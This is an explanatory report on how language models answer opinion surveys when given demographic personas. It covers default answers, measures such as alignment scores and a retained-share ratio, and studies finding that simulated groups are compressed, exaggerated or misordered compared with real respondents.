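# Cultural and political defaults of language models under demographic persona prompts

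## How language models are given identities and asked survey questions

A large language model is a computer program that generates text by predicting what comes next. Since the early 2020s, social scientists have used these models to imitate people who answer opinion surveys. The researcher uses a persona prompt to tell the model whom to answer as, then gives it a survey question and compares its answer with those of real respondents who fit the description. A demographic persona is an identity described by attributes such as age, sex, race, education, country or party. A model's default answer is the one it gives when the researcher assigns no identity.

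Persona prompts change a model's answers, but often by less than the differences among real people would suggest, and simulated members of the same group tend to answer too much alike. The apparent size of each problem depends on which people the model is compared with, what the researcher counts as its answer, and the kind of model.

### The human side of the comparison

The usual benchmark for American politics is the American National Election Studies (ANES), which have surveyed citizens before and after every presidential election since 1948, according to the University of Michigan. The catalogue entry at the data archive ICPSR, *American National Election Study (ANES) Series*, lists questions on parties, candidates, national and international issues, and how respondents voted.

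The polling organisation Pew Research Center covers a wider range of topics, from guns to family life. Its figures for human opinion are themselves estimates from surveys of its American Trends Panel, a standing group of roughly 10,000 randomly selected adults who have agreed to take surveys regularly (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel*). The panel began in 2014 and had reached its 198th survey by August 2026. Of the 5,602 panelists sampled for that survey, 5,166 responded, but the response rate was 3% when counting everyone who had declined to join the panel or later dropped out (Pew Research Center, *The American Trends Panel survey methodology*, 2026).

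Comparisons between countries mostly draw on the World Values Survey. Its researchers have worked in over 120 countries since 1981. Those countries hold almost 90% of the world's population, according to the University of Michigan's *World Values Survey (WVS)*. EUI's *World Values Survey* lists religion, gender equality, democratisation and well-being among the subjects of the common questionnaire they use. The World Values Survey dates its eighth wave to 2024–2026.

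The Political Compass Test, by contrast, is a website where visitors agree or disagree with 62 propositions and receive a position on two axes, one from economic left to right and the other from authoritarian to libertarian. Its makers say they added the social axis because people wrongly use "left" and "right" to describe social attitudes as well as economic ones. Critics have objected to both the wording and the scoring. The test also has no random sample of people to compare models with, so researchers can place a model on the site's chart but can't tell from its score which population it resembles.

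### From token probabilities to an opinion distribution

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it computes the probability of each token in its vocabulary coming next. In an example from *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2023), "home" may be likely after "Can you come" and "bananas" very unlikely, but changing "come" to "eat" reverses this. To write a passage, the program draws one token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. A setting called temperature controls how it draws. At a temperature of 1, the program draws tokens in proportion to their probabilities. Near 0, it almost always picks the most likely token, even when that token has a probability of 51% and another has 49%.

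A multiple-choice question therefore permits two quite different readings. The researcher can look at the probabilities of the answer letters without letting the model write anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, did this with 1,498 questions from Pew's panel. Suppose a model assigns 30% to "A", 15% to "B", 5% to "C", and the remaining half to all the other tokens that might come next. The researchers drop that half and rescale what is left:

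share of option *i* = *p*(*i*) / [*p*(A) + *p*(B) + *p*(C)]

This gives 60%, 30% and 10%, which they call the model's opinion distribution. They exclude the refusal option from this calculation and measure it separately. The distribution has the same form as a poll result, and its name may lead readers to treat it as one, but the percentages describe uncertainty about the next token, not the answers of a population of respondents.

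Santurkar and colleagues compare such a distribution with the human one using the 1-Wasserstein distance *W*, which takes account of the order of the options. *W* is the minimum total movement needed to turn one distribution into the other, where each amount of probability moved is multiplied by the number of steps it moves. The alignment score on a question with *N* options is 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1). If everyone in a poll chose "a great deal" on a four-point scale, a model that put all its probability on the next option, "a fair amount", would score 0.67, and one that put it all on the last option, "not at all", would score 0.

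The other method is to let the model write an answer and record which option it chose. One written answer gives no percentages, so the researcher has to ask the question many times, or ask each of many personas once, and count the answers. If a model always replied with just a letter and the researcher sampled at a temperature of 1, the counts would approach the opinion distribution. In practice, a model may begin its reply with "Sure" or decline to answer. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) put 414 of the Pew questions to six models trained to follow instructions and checked whether the most likely letter matched the choice in the written reply. The two differed in 66.2% of cases for the smallest Llama 2 chat model and in 13.3% for the largest. Refusals were a major reason. The smallest model refused about half the questions in writing, whereas Santurkar and colleagues, using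 letter probabilities from other models, had found refusal rates as low as 1–2%.

Those models date from 2023, and the disagreement was smaller in larger models, so the percentages can't be assumed to hold for current systems. But they show that "the model's answer" can refer to two measurements that sometimes differ.

### Base models, post-trained models and the characters they portray

Reading letters made sense for the first models. A base model is trained only to predict text, so it may follow a question with more questions or an essay instead of an answer. *Look at the Text* (2024) gives this as the reason for ranking the options by probability instead of interpreting the reply. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was a base model. When Argyle and colleagues had it list four words describing Republicans, one reply ran past twenty items, and another turned into a declaration of love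 for Jesus Christ.

A post-trained model is a base model that has been trained further to follow instructions and act as an assistant, commonly using people's ratings of its replies. This training makes the model's written answers easier to use, but it also changes the probabilities the model assigns to each answer. Santurkar and colleagues found that text-davinci-003, a post-trained OpenAI model of the time, typically assigned more than 99% probability to a single option, even on questions that divide Americans. Such a model gives the same answer nearly every time a question is repeated, so a researcher who wants varied answers has to vary the personas.

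Post-training also affects who is supposed to be answering. The trained network can continue a bishop's sermon as readily as an atheist's blog, and the bishop and the atheist are characters in the text. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) makes this distinction by calling the characters "simulacra" and the system that produces them a "simulator", which consists of the base model, the procedure for drawing tokens and a user interface. According to the paper, a character can role-play having goals and agency, but the simulator has no agency of its own, and with a chatbot it is "role-play all the way down".

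If that is right, the helpful assistant users normally meet (the Assistant persona) is also a character, and a post-trained model's default answers are given in character. Assigning the model an identity would then replace one role with another. However, the paper offers this as a way of thinking about the systems, and it allows that a network may have leanings that appear in every role it plays.

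### One question, three prompts

In July 2021 Pew asked its panelists whether a decline in the share of Americans who belong to an organised religion was good or bad for society, and offered five options from "very good" to "very bad". To get a model's default answer, a researcher gives it only the question and the lettered options.

To assign a demographic persona in the second person, the researcher puts a profile before the survey question, such as "You are a 70-year-old white woman living in Texas. You finished high school, go to church every week and vote Republican." The question and answer options stay the same.

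The third version is written as an interview transcript. An interviewer asks the respondent's sex ("female") and then her age ("70"), followed by her race, state, schooling, church attendance and party, and she answers each question. The interviewer then asks the question about religion, and the transcript ends where her answer would go. The model isn't told to pretend and only has to continue the document, which is what a base model does anyway, whereas the second-person profile works best with a model that follows instructions.

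Santurkar and colleagues tried three other ways of giving a model an identity: a previous survey answer, a short free-text biography, and an instruction to pretend to be, say, a Democrat. For each question, they kept whichever brought the model closest to the group. This is a generous test of whether a model can take on an identity, since the wording of a prompt can change the answer.

### Silicon samples and algorithmic fidelity

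Argyle and colleagues, a group of political scientists and computer scientists at Brigham Young University, started from a problem of sampling. The people who wrote GPT-3's training text are not a cross-section of the electorate, so its default answers could not stand for the country even if the model had learned accurately how each kind of person votes. Their remedy was to take the mix of people from a real survey. If *V* is a vote and *B* a respondent's background, then

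*P*(*V*) = Σ *P*(*V* | *B*) *P*(*B*), summed over backgrounds.

The first factor comes from the model and the second from the ANES. For every human respondent, the researchers wrote a short first-person backstory ("Politically, I am a strong Republican") and had GPT-3 complete it. The resulting set of answers is called a silicon sample. The first of their three studies cost $29, while one survey provider, according to The Conway Daily Sun, charges tens of thousands of dollars for a ten-minute survey of 1,000 people.

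The weak point is the first factor, because the correction works only if the model has the conditional probabilities right. Argyle and colleagues call the property they need algorithmic fidelity, meaning the degree to which relationships among ideas, attitudes and social circumstances in the model mirror those in human groups. They propose four criteria for it:

- *Social science Turing test*: people cannot tell the generated responses from human ones.
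- *Backward continuity*: a reader can infer key elements of the respondent's background from the response.
- *Forward continuity*: the response follows naturally from the backstory in form, tone and content.
- *Pattern correspondence*: ideas, demographics and behaviour relate to one another as they do in human data.

They set no numerical thresholds and ask instead for repeated support across data sources, measures and groups.

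Their first study addressed the first two criteria. They had GPT-3 describe Democrats and Republicans in four-word lists, mixed these with lists by real survey participants, and hired 2,873 people to judge them. The judges thought that humans had written 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 59.5% of the human lists and 52.2% of GPT-3's, compared with the 33% expected by chance.

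The second study matched silicon samples to the ANES in three presidential elections. The researchers read the probabilities that "In 2016, I voted for" would continue with either major candidate, rather than generating text. They counted a vote as Republican if the Republican candidate's probability was above one half.

| Election | Republican share, GPT-3 | Republican share, ANES | Individual votes matched | Matched among pure independents |
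|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2012 | 39.1% | 40.4% | 85% | 59% |
| 2016 | 43.2% | 47.7% | 87% | 62% |
| 2020 | 47.2% | 41.2% | 89% | 53% |

GPT-3's training text ended in 2019, so it cannot have contained the 2020 result. But vote choice is about the most favourable test of a persona prompt, because the backstories included the respondent's party and ideology, and an American's party usually predicts their vote. Among strong partisans, the match was 97% in all three years. Among independents, whose votes had to be predicted from the rest of the profile, it was not far above 50%.

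In the third study, which used the interview format, the researchers gave GPT-3 a respondent's answers to eleven questions from the 2016 ANES and had it answer a twelfth, leaving out each question in turn. They then measured how strongly each pair of answers was associated in the human data and in the GPT-3 data, using Cramér's *V*, which runs from 0 to 1. The human and GPT-3 values differed by an average of only 0.026.

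The answers matched much less well. In the appendix to their preprint, Argyle and colleagues (2022) report that GPT-3 filled in "white" for 97% of respondents, compared with the 80% who were white, and "male" for 76%, compared with the 48% who were men. Among voters, 52% of the silicon sample chose "someone else" over Clinton and Trump, compared with 8% of the real sample. These answers were sampled at a temperature of 0.7; near 0, GPT-3 filled in "white" for every respondent. Cramér's *V* adjusts for how common each answer is, so these mismatches could barely affect it, and a sample can do well on pattern correspondence even if its answers vary far too little.

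The 97% is an early example of an answer that barely depended on the rest of the profile. GPT-3 had about ten other facts about each person, including party, education and age, and wrote "white" almost regardless of them. Most first-person American text in its training data may have come from white writers. The order of the options may also have mattered, since the interviewer in the transcript named "white" and "male" first, although "someone else" came last and was still chosen often. Or the model may treat a white man as the default whatever the format. When a model's opinions about religion, immigration or the family hardly change with the persona, it is similarly unclear what they reflect.

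## What it means for a default answer to survive a persona

A researcher has to ask the model the same question with no profile to find out whether an answer such as GPT-3's "white" is a default that has survived the persona. If the two answers match, the persona hasn't changed the answer. Often, though, the persona answer differs from both the default and the real group's answer, and its distance from the real answer doesn't show how much of the default remains. A simulated group can also match the real group's average exactly and still misrepresent its members.

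### Four ways to misrepresent a group

A group of personas shows a pull toward the default when its average differs from the real group's average in the direction of the model's default answer. Within-group compression means members of the simulated group differ from one another less than real members do. Between-group exaggeration means the simulated groups differ from each other more than the real groups do. A simulation can also put groups in the wrong order, for example by making the old more favourable to a policy than the young when the reverse is true. "Flattening" can refer to either the pull or the compression, although neither implies the other.

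Suppose that three young and three old people rate a policy from 0 to 10, and that the model's default rating is 9. In these invented figures, each simulation has only one fault:

| Sample | Young | Old | Average of all six | Young minus old | Range within each group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real people | 4, 6, 8 | 2, 4, 6 | 5 | +2 | 4 |
| Pull toward the default | 5, 7, 9 | 3, 5, 7 | 6 | +2 | 4 |
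| Within-group compression | 5, 6, 7 | 3, 4, 5 | 5 | +2 | 2 |
| Between-group exaggeration | 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5 | 5 | +4 | 4 |
| Wrong order | 2, 4, 6 | 4, 6, 8 | 5 | −2 | 4 |

A single summary statistic can hide which fault is present. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, measure stereotyping with η² (eta-squared), the share of variation in the answers that lies between groups. For the real people in the table, it is 0.27. It rises to 0.60 in both the compressed sample, where variation within groups has shrunk, and the exaggerated sample, where variation between groups has grown. When the young and the old swap places, it stays at 0.27. Chen and colleagues report that political views explain about 1.5% of the variation in Americans' confidence in banks, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. Compression, exaggeration or both could cause this increase. They also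 measured the gaps between groups directly and found that the models inflated them two- to fourfold, so exaggeration is at least part of the problem.

Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, measured the gap between parties separately from the spread of answers within each party. They gave three models the age, gender, race, education, party and ideology of real American respondents. The simulated gap between Democrats and Republicans was 1.39 to 2.23 times the real one, while the spread within each party was only 0.41 to 0.91 times the real spread. Chance explains little of this, since the same ratios between two human samples were 0.98–1.09 for the gap and 1.00–1.04 for the spread.

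Compression is sometimes much more severe. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), silicon samples had only about 24% of the standard deviation found in the World Values Survey. Compression can also occur when the groups are mostly in the right order. In a preregistered test reported in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), simulated respondents agreed with one another more than people did, but their answers showed which questions would separate groups, and in which direction, for three of the four demographic attributes tested.

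Models answering as personas can reverse a real difference between age groups. Li, Rettinger and Beyer (2026), in *Do LLMs Reproduce the Age Gap in Loneliness?*, had three models answer a loneliness questionnaire as younger and older adults in four European countries. Scores ranged from 3 to 9, with higher scores meaning lonelier. In a 2022 survey, people aged 18–34 were lonelier on average than people aged 65 or older in all four countries. Mistral Small 4 reversed this order in France, Italy and Poland, and GPT-5.6 Terra reversed it in Italy and Poland, under each of three prompt wordings. Mistral's young French personas averaged 5.09, almost the same as the 5.05 of real young adults, but its older French personas averaged 6.02, compared with 4.06 for real older adults.

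In France, DeepSeek V4 Flash produced a gap of 0.93 points between age groups, close to the real gap of 1.00. Both groups scored about 0.7 points too low, so the errors cancelled in the difference. This estimate of the gap is less firm because some of the older personas' answers were unusable. A model can also get the overall average right and the difference between groups wrong. If it overstates one group's answer by half a point and understates that of an equally large group by half a point, the average is exact but the difference is off by a whole point. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) derives this for a study that compares people by political affiliation.

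### The retained share

The retained share puts a number on the pull toward the default. For one question,

*R* = (persona answer − human answer) / (default answer − human answer)

where all three answers are percentages or averages on the same scale. If a model's default is 100%, the human figure 60% and the persona answer 80%, then *R* = 20/40 = 0.5, and half of the original distance remains. A value of 1 means that the default is untouched, and 0 that the persona has reached the human figure. Below 0, the persona has overshot, landing on the other side of the human figure from the default. Above 1, it has moved the answer away from the real group. In the invented example, *R* for the whole sample is 0.25 in the row with the pull and 0 in the three rows with other faults.

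*R* is this report's own measure. The most similar published measure comes from *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025), which covers a different task, rewriting a text to be, for example, more formal. That measure divides the remaining error in the requested direction by the size of the requested change. With a single attribute, it equals *R* without its sign, so a rewrite that makes half the requested change gets the same score as one that makes 1.5 times the requested change. For a simulated opinion, these are different failures, because only the one that falls short still leans toward the default.

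Rearranging the definition shows what a pull does to groups:

persona answer = (1 − *R*) × human answer + *R* × default answer

If two groups have the same *R* and the model has a single default, subtracting one group's equation from the other's removes the default, and the simulated gap is (1 − *R*) times the real gap. With *R* at 0.5, the simulated gap is half the real one. An equal pull on both parties therefore can't produce the inflated gaps that Bang and colleagues found, which require an overshoot or a pull that differs between the parties. With *R* above 1, the groups swap places.

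Mistral's older French personas are an example of *R* above 1. When Li and colleagues left the age out of the prompt, the model's average for France fell between the two human averages. If we treat that average as the default, *R* for the older group is at least about 2. Stating the age produced most of the error, so the model would have come closer to real older people without it. The error fits the stereotype of the lonely old person, though the experiment can't establish that the stereotype caused it. *Whose Norms?* (2026) also found that personas can move answers away from human rates, depending on the country and the model family.

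*R* is unreliable when the model's default is close to the human figure. The denominator is then near zero, so a sampling error of a few points can make the ratio very large or change its sign. Measuring how much of the default remains is also not useful in this case, because a default that already matches the group needs no correction.

### Eight Korean policy questions

Calculating *R* requires the default answer as well as the persona and human answers. Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) report all three for eight policy questions in *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*. They took the questions from two South Korean surveys, one on the environment with 3,008 respondents and one on the low birth rate with 2,800, and reduced each question to a choice between two positions. They used 640 synthetic Korean profiles as personas, with equal numbers in every combination of sex, age,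 education and region.

The main model, OpenAI's GPT-6-sol, answered under four conditions: no persona, the sentence "You are a South Korean citizen", a profile with only the four demographic attributes, and a full profile with occupation, household and a written background. All prompts were in Korean, so even the default answers, given without a persona, may reflect a cue about the country.

With no persona, the model's percentages differed from the survey's by 41 points on average. The citizen prompt reduced this gap only to 39 points, and it changed the answer by more than two points on just one of the eight questions. The four attributes reduced the average gap to 30 points. With the full narrative added, the gap was 31 points.

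The table gives the percentage choosing the position named in the first column. The last two columns apply the retained share to these figures.

| Question and position | No persona | Demographics only | Full narrative | People | *R*, demographics | *R*, narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work–family: flexible hours over higher leave pay | 100 | 100 | 100 | 61 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Environmental priority: environment over growth | 100 | 95 | 90 | 68 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
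| Education–care: childcare over a better curriculum | 100 | 90 | 79 | 58 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| Economic support: tax benefits over cash | 0 | 15 | 11 | 56 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| Climate technology: renewables over recycling | 100 | 76 | 12 | 51 | 0.51 | −0.80 |
| Environmental means: penalties over voluntary effort | 18 | 38 | 43 | 54 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Climate strategy: adaptation over energy transition | 1 | 89 | 97 | 70 | −0.28 | −0.39 |
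| Housing: easier loans over reserved homes | 49 | 97 | 98 | 53 | undefined | undefined |

On flexible hours, the default survived the demographic persona completely. On the environment and economic growth, 84% of the original distance from the public's answer remained, and on tax benefits 73%. On climate strategy, GPT-6-sol moved too far. It almost never chose adaptation by default but chose it for 89% of the demographic personas, a shift of 88 points when 69 would have matched the public's answer. The resulting error of 19 points is close to the 16-point error on environmental penalties, where the model moved too little.

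The full narrative made the overshooting worse. On climate technology, the demographic personas moved support for renewables to 76%, about halfway from the default to the public's 51%. Adding occupations and life stories took it down to 12%. Across the seven questions other than housing, the errors total 199 points with demographics only and 204 with the full narrative. The part of the error that comes from moving past the public's answer rises from 19 points to 66.

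Averaging *R* would be misleading here, because overshoots cancel retained defaults. When the narrative is added, the average over the seven questions falls from 0.57 to 0.30, which looks like progress although the answers are no closer to the public's. Neither an error without a direction nor the distance between a simulated and a real country on a map of cultural values can distinguish a retained default from an overshoot.

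These values also depend on how the question was asked. The people in the surveys had mostly ranked their choices among five to nine options, and the researchers converted the rankings into percentages for the two positions. When Jang and colleagues gave the full personas the original questionnaire and scored it the same way, the average gap on seven comparable questions was 31 points, about the same as before. But support for renewables rose from 12% to 94%. The narrative's large overshoot on climate technology therefore depends on the forced choice between two positions.

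### A default of 49%

On housing, the formula gives (97 − 53) / (49 − 53) = −11, which is meaningless because the default of 49% comes from only 80 answers. Its margin of error is about 11 points, so the true figure could just as easily be above the public's 53% as below it.

A default near 50% may mean that GPT-6-sol has a divided opinion and chooses each position about half the time regardless of order, or that it chooses whichever position is listed first. The researchers randomized the order for each of the 80 answers, so a model that always chose the first position would also end up near 50%. The appendices don't give results by order, so we can't tell from the paper which explanation is right. The same is true of the 50% under the citizen prompt.

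Two other models gave clearer defaults on housing. In 60 answers covering both orders, GPT-6-luna chose easier loans every time and GPT-4.1-mini never did, so order can't explain either result. With full personas, GPT-6-luna chose easier loans in 100% of cases (*R* = 1.00) and GPT-4.1-mini in 23% (*R* = 0.57). But GPT-4.1-mini's default on childcare was exactly 50%, which raises the same doubt as GPT-6-sol's default on housing.

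Whatever explains the 49%, personas made GPT-6-sol's answer worse, replacing a figure close to the public's with near-unanimity. With the original questionnaire, the personas were also nearly unanimous, but about a different option, a dedicated supply of housing, which 98.8% of them put among their top two choices, compared with 33.7% of people.

### Groups and individuals in the Korean survey

The full personas didn't reproduce differences between groups either. Jang and colleagues made 110 comparisons between pairs of groups, such as men and women or younger and older people. GPT-6-sol got the direction of the difference right in 49, reversed it in 51 and produced ties in 10. Small differences in the human survey could be noise, but the model did no better on the 39 comparisons in which the real groups differed by more than five points, getting 14 right and reversing 19. None of the six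 models tested got the direction right in more than 51 of the 110, and their average gaps from the public ranged from 23 to 31 points.

When the default pulls one group's answers more strongly than another's, it can create a difference between the groups that hardly exists in reality. Among real respondents, 57% of men and 56% of women preferred tax benefits to cash. Among GPT-6-sol's full personas, 19% of men and 3% of women did. Since the default was 0%, *R* is 0.67 for men and 0.95 for women, so a one-point difference between the groups becomes a 16-point difference.

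The models did much better at ordering groups on a different issue. Using records from a 2017 survey on whether to finish two nuclear reactors, the researchers built 498 personas from respondents' age, sex, province, occupation and party. Where real groups differed by more than five points, the models ordered them correctly in 17 to 21 of 21 comparisons, but the simulated group percentages were still off by 10 to 32 points on average. The profiles now included party, and the issue was a well-known political dispute, so the comparison doesn't show which change helped.

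Doudkin (2026), in *Marginal Fidelity Does Not Establish User Simulation in Demographic Synthetic Survey Panels*, similarly found that personas reproduced the order of thirty American demographic groups better than the levels of their answers. When personas gave a probability for each answer option, the median correlations with human figures across groups were 0.79 and 0.86 for two models. Choosing groups to cover a wide range of human differences probably inflated these correlations. The levels were so far off that using the national percentages for every group would have been more accurate. Doudkin discloses a commercial interest in synthetic panels, though these results cast doubt on how the industry usually validates them.

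Within-group compression needs a separate test. On a question with two options, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the proportion choosing one option, so a group that goes from 61% to 100% necessarily loses all its variety. Such a question can't distinguish compression from a pull toward an extreme default. The original questionnaire allows more variety because respondents pick a first and a second choice from a longer list. On three environmental questions, two GPT-6-sol personas with the same sex, age group, education and region chose the identical pair 46 to 47% of the time, compared with 4 to 8% for two real people matched in the same way.

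### What a test has to record

To distinguish a remaining default from other errors, a study needs to measure the model's answers without a persona, using the same wording, answer format, language and temperature as the persona answers. The Korean comparison falls slightly short because it used a temperature of 1 without a persona, 0.7 with demographics only and 0 with the full narrative. The average gap for the full personas stayed at 31 points when they were rerun at a temperature of 1, so the difference in temperature probably matters little for the overall result, though it could matter for a single question. A study should also report the number of default answers and break them down by the order of the options.

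A model can estimate a group's answers well and still answer differently when it plays a member of that group, so asking it to estimate public opinion doesn't reveal its default. Doudkin had models state what percentage of the population would choose each option, and these estimates were closer to published surveys than the answers of persona panels that had to select options. Li and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Terra missed the French age gap in loneliness by 0.04 points when it estimated the gap, but by 0.76 when it answered as individual people.

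Researchers need the persona and human answers for each group, with their sampling errors, and they need the individual answers as well as the averages. Asking each persona the same question more than once also helps. Otherwise, personas that differ from one another look the same as personas that each answer at random, and this randomness can hide compression. When Jang and colleagues repeated the Korean questions, GPT-6-sol changed 16% of its answers, even at a temperature of 0.

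Even *R* = 0 on every question wouldn't guarantee realistic simulated respondents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared respondents' complete sets of answers to 100 questions. They measured the distance from each real respondent to the most similar simulated one, took the 95th percentile, and divided it by the same figure for real respondents and their nearest human neighbours. A ratio of 1 means the simulation covers the population about as well as another human sample would.

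Six models had ratios between 1.20 and 1.37 on two American surveys. A baseline that drew each answer independently from the human percentages, ignoring any connection between one person's opinions, did better than all of them, with ratios of 1.16 and 1.25. After the researchers adjusted the simulated answers to match the human percentages on every question, the models' ratios were still between 1.13 and 1.23.

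*R* also describes only where the answers fall, and a persona answer can be close to the default without being influenced by it. Comparing models with different defaults on the same question gives better evidence of influence. On housing, GPT-6-luna and GPT-4.1-mini had opposite defaults, and each model's persona answers leaned toward that model's default. GPT-6-sol's default was in the middle, yet 98% of its full personas chose easier loans, so something the persona prompt added must have caused that near-unanimity.

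## Simulated American respondents compared with real ones

When a model answers wrongly under a persona, it may be keeping its default opinion or caricaturing the persona's group. American surveys are well suited to telling these errors apart because they record respondents' parties along with their opinions. The models in the earliest studies, from 2023, are now long out of date. They leaned clearly by default, but later work has found caricature to be at least as large a problem.

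### Alignment scores on Pew's questions

Santurkar and colleagues compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 demographic groups on their 1,498 Pew questions. A model's alignment score with a group is the average of 1 − *W*/(*N* − 1) over the questions, where *W* is again the distance between the model's answers and the group's.

Suppose half of a group answers "a great deal" on a four-point scale and the other half "not at all". A model that puts all its probability on "a great deal" is three steps away from half the group, so *W* is 1.5 and the score is 0.5. Putting all the probability on any of the other three options also gives 0.5. But a model that spreads its probability evenly over the four options scores 0.83, since only half of that probability has to move, and only by one step. On a divisive question, a model that guesses at random therefore scores higher than one that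 always gives the same answer.

This helps to explain why ada, the smallest of the nine models, had the highest scores with Democrats, Republicans and independents alike. The table compares three larger OpenAI models. The first is a base model, and the other two are later versions trained with human feedback.

| Model | Democrats, no identity | Republicans, no identity | Democrats, identity assigned | Republicans, identity assigned |
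|---|---|---|---|---|
| davinci (base) | 0.781 | 0.769 | 0.840 | 0.832 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.762 | 0.742 | 0.817 | 0.812 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.718 | 0.679 | 0.767 | 0.748 |

With no identity assigned, text-davinci-003 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.039, compared with 0.012 for the base model. It generally leaned toward liberal, educated and wealthy people, but was closer to conservatives on religion. It was also further from Democrats than the base model was, so a lean to the left can't be the whole explanation. Its near-certainty was probably a larger factor. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, whereas most but not all Democrats approve of him.

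Assigning an identity raised both parties' scores by 0.05 to 0.07 and halved the gap between them. These figures are only a rough guide, because the scores with an identity come from 500 especially contentious questions rather than all 1,498. Those scores also use the best of three prompts for each question, which would raise the average even if the prompts differed only by chance. When Santurkar and colleagues compared the two conditions on the same 500 questions, most models improved by about the same amount for every group, so the groups that the models had matched poorly still had lower scores than the others.

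An alignment score has no direction. A Republican persona that remains too liberal and one that has become too conservative can both score 0.75.

### Warmth toward parties and other groups

In *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data?*, Bisbee, Clinton and colleagues (2024) used a question that does show direction, the feeling thermometer, which asks people to rate a group from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). They took the profiles of 7,530 respondents to the 2016 and 2020 ANES and had GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, answer 30 times as each respondent. The profiles included party, ideology and interest in politics as well as age, gender, race, education, income and marital status.

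GPT-3.5's overall averages for the eleven groups that both samples rated were close to the survey's. They fell in roughly the same order, and each was within one standard deviation of the real average, though this is a loose standard because a standard deviation here is around 20 points.

The simulated averages matched the real ones less closely when the researchers split respondents by party. Simulated Democrats rated liberals more warmly and conservatives more coldly than real Democrats did, often by 10 to 20 points. Simulated Republicans, especially Black Republicans, were also too extreme, in the opposite direction. Responses within each simulated group varied less than those within the real group.

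Both errors make a researcher who plans a study with simulated answers underestimate how many respondents it needs. For example, a study might aim to detect whether partisans' preference for their own party over the other has grown since 2012. It had grown by 7.8 points in the ANES, with a standard deviation of 31.4, and by 12.5 points in the simulated data, with a standard deviation of 16.1. The number of respondents needed rises roughly with the square of the ratio of the standard deviation to the difference. For an 80% chance of detecting the change, the study would need 129 people based on the real data, but only 16 based on the simulated data.

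Bisbee and colleagues then estimated how each attribute was related to warmth toward each group, holding the other attributes constant. The real and simulated data gave significantly different regression coefficients in 48% of cases, and in 32% of those the simulated coefficient had the opposite sign. A researcher using the simulated data would therefore have gotten the direction of the relationship wrong for about 15% of all the coefficients. The coefficients for ideology were the most accurate. Those for party mostly had the right sign but were too large, and many of the others were much worse.

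To find out which parts of the profile mattered, the researchers repeated the exercise with only the political attributes and then with only the demographic ones. GPT-3.5 was about as accurate with the political attributes alone as with the full profile, so adding age, race, education and income made almost no difference. With only the demographic attributes, its errors grew sharply for ratings of the parties, liberals, conservatives, gays and lesbians, and Muslims, but not for most racial and religious groups. Studies that include party in their demographic personas therefore test something quite different from studies that leave it out.

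### Party as a substitute for the whole person

In 2026, Bang and colleagues compared Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B-A4B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol with between 622 and 1,284 respondents in each of three American surveys. The models relied on a persona's party far beyond the questions about parties for which this is reasonable. One survey asked about climate policy, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A real person's view on veterans' care is only a weak guide to their view on climate policy. Among the personas, opinions on different issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as among people, and party explained 2.5 to 7.6 times as much of the variation in answers.

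GPT-6.1 Sol was the most extreme on every measure, but it answered all of a persona's questions at once, whereas the other two models answered them separately. Having its earlier answers in context may have made it more consistent, so its result may not mean that the problem grows as models improve. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, found the same excess of consistency in a much broader test of 28 models on 52 questions from the 2024 General Social Survey.

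Bang and colleagues found a larger gap between parties and a smaller spread within them among simulated respondents than among real ones, and these two differences are enough to explain why party matters so much in the simulated answers. Suppose two equally large parties have averages 1 point apart and a standard deviation of 1.5 within each. The variance is 0.5² = 0.25 between the parties and 1.5² = 2.25 within them, so party explains 10% of the total. On the survey about climate and taxes, Qwen's simulated gap was 1.84 times the real one, and its spread was 0.91 times the real one. Applying these ratios to the example raises party's share to 31%, and applying GPT-6.1 Sol's ratios, 2.23 and 0.41, raises it to 77%. These shares are 3.1 and 7.7 times the original 10%, close to the 3.2 and 7.6 times that the researchers measured.

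Pulling every simulated respondent equally toward a single default can't account for this. It would shrink the spread within parties by the same fraction as the gap between them, so party would still explain 10% of the variation, and the correlations between issues wouldn't change.

A default may still be present that these measures can't detect. If a model made every answer a point more liberal, the gap, the spread and the correlations would all stay the same.

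Pew similarly found, using its own questions, that synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal (Smith, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

### Adding randomness or adding individuality

The usual remedies are to raise the temperature, tell the model that real people hold mixed views, or give each persona a life story. All three can reduce the correlations between issues, but perhaps only by making the answers more random. If two opinions have a correlation of 0.6 and half the variation in each answer is noise, the measured correlation falls to 0.3. The personas would then resemble the public on this measure, but each would give a different answer if asked again.

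Bang and colleagues checked for this with test-retest reliability, the correlation between two answers by the same person to the same question. Most respondents to the survey on climate and taxes answered it again after ten days. Some had probably changed their minds by then, so the human figure is a minimum. The table gives each result as a multiple of the human one. In every row except the last, the researchers had adjusted the answers to match the distribution within each party and tuned the remedies on separate data.

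| Personas | Correlation between issues, Qwen | Reliability, Qwen | Correlation between issues, Gemma | Reliability, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic and political profile | 1.21 | 0.52 | 2.03 | 0.98 |
| Higher temperature | 0.86 | 0.34 | 1.92 | 0.90 |
| Instruction to be diverse | 1.06 | 0.44 | 1.72 | 0.90 |
| First-person backstory | 0.86 | 0.33 | 1.68 | 0.85 |
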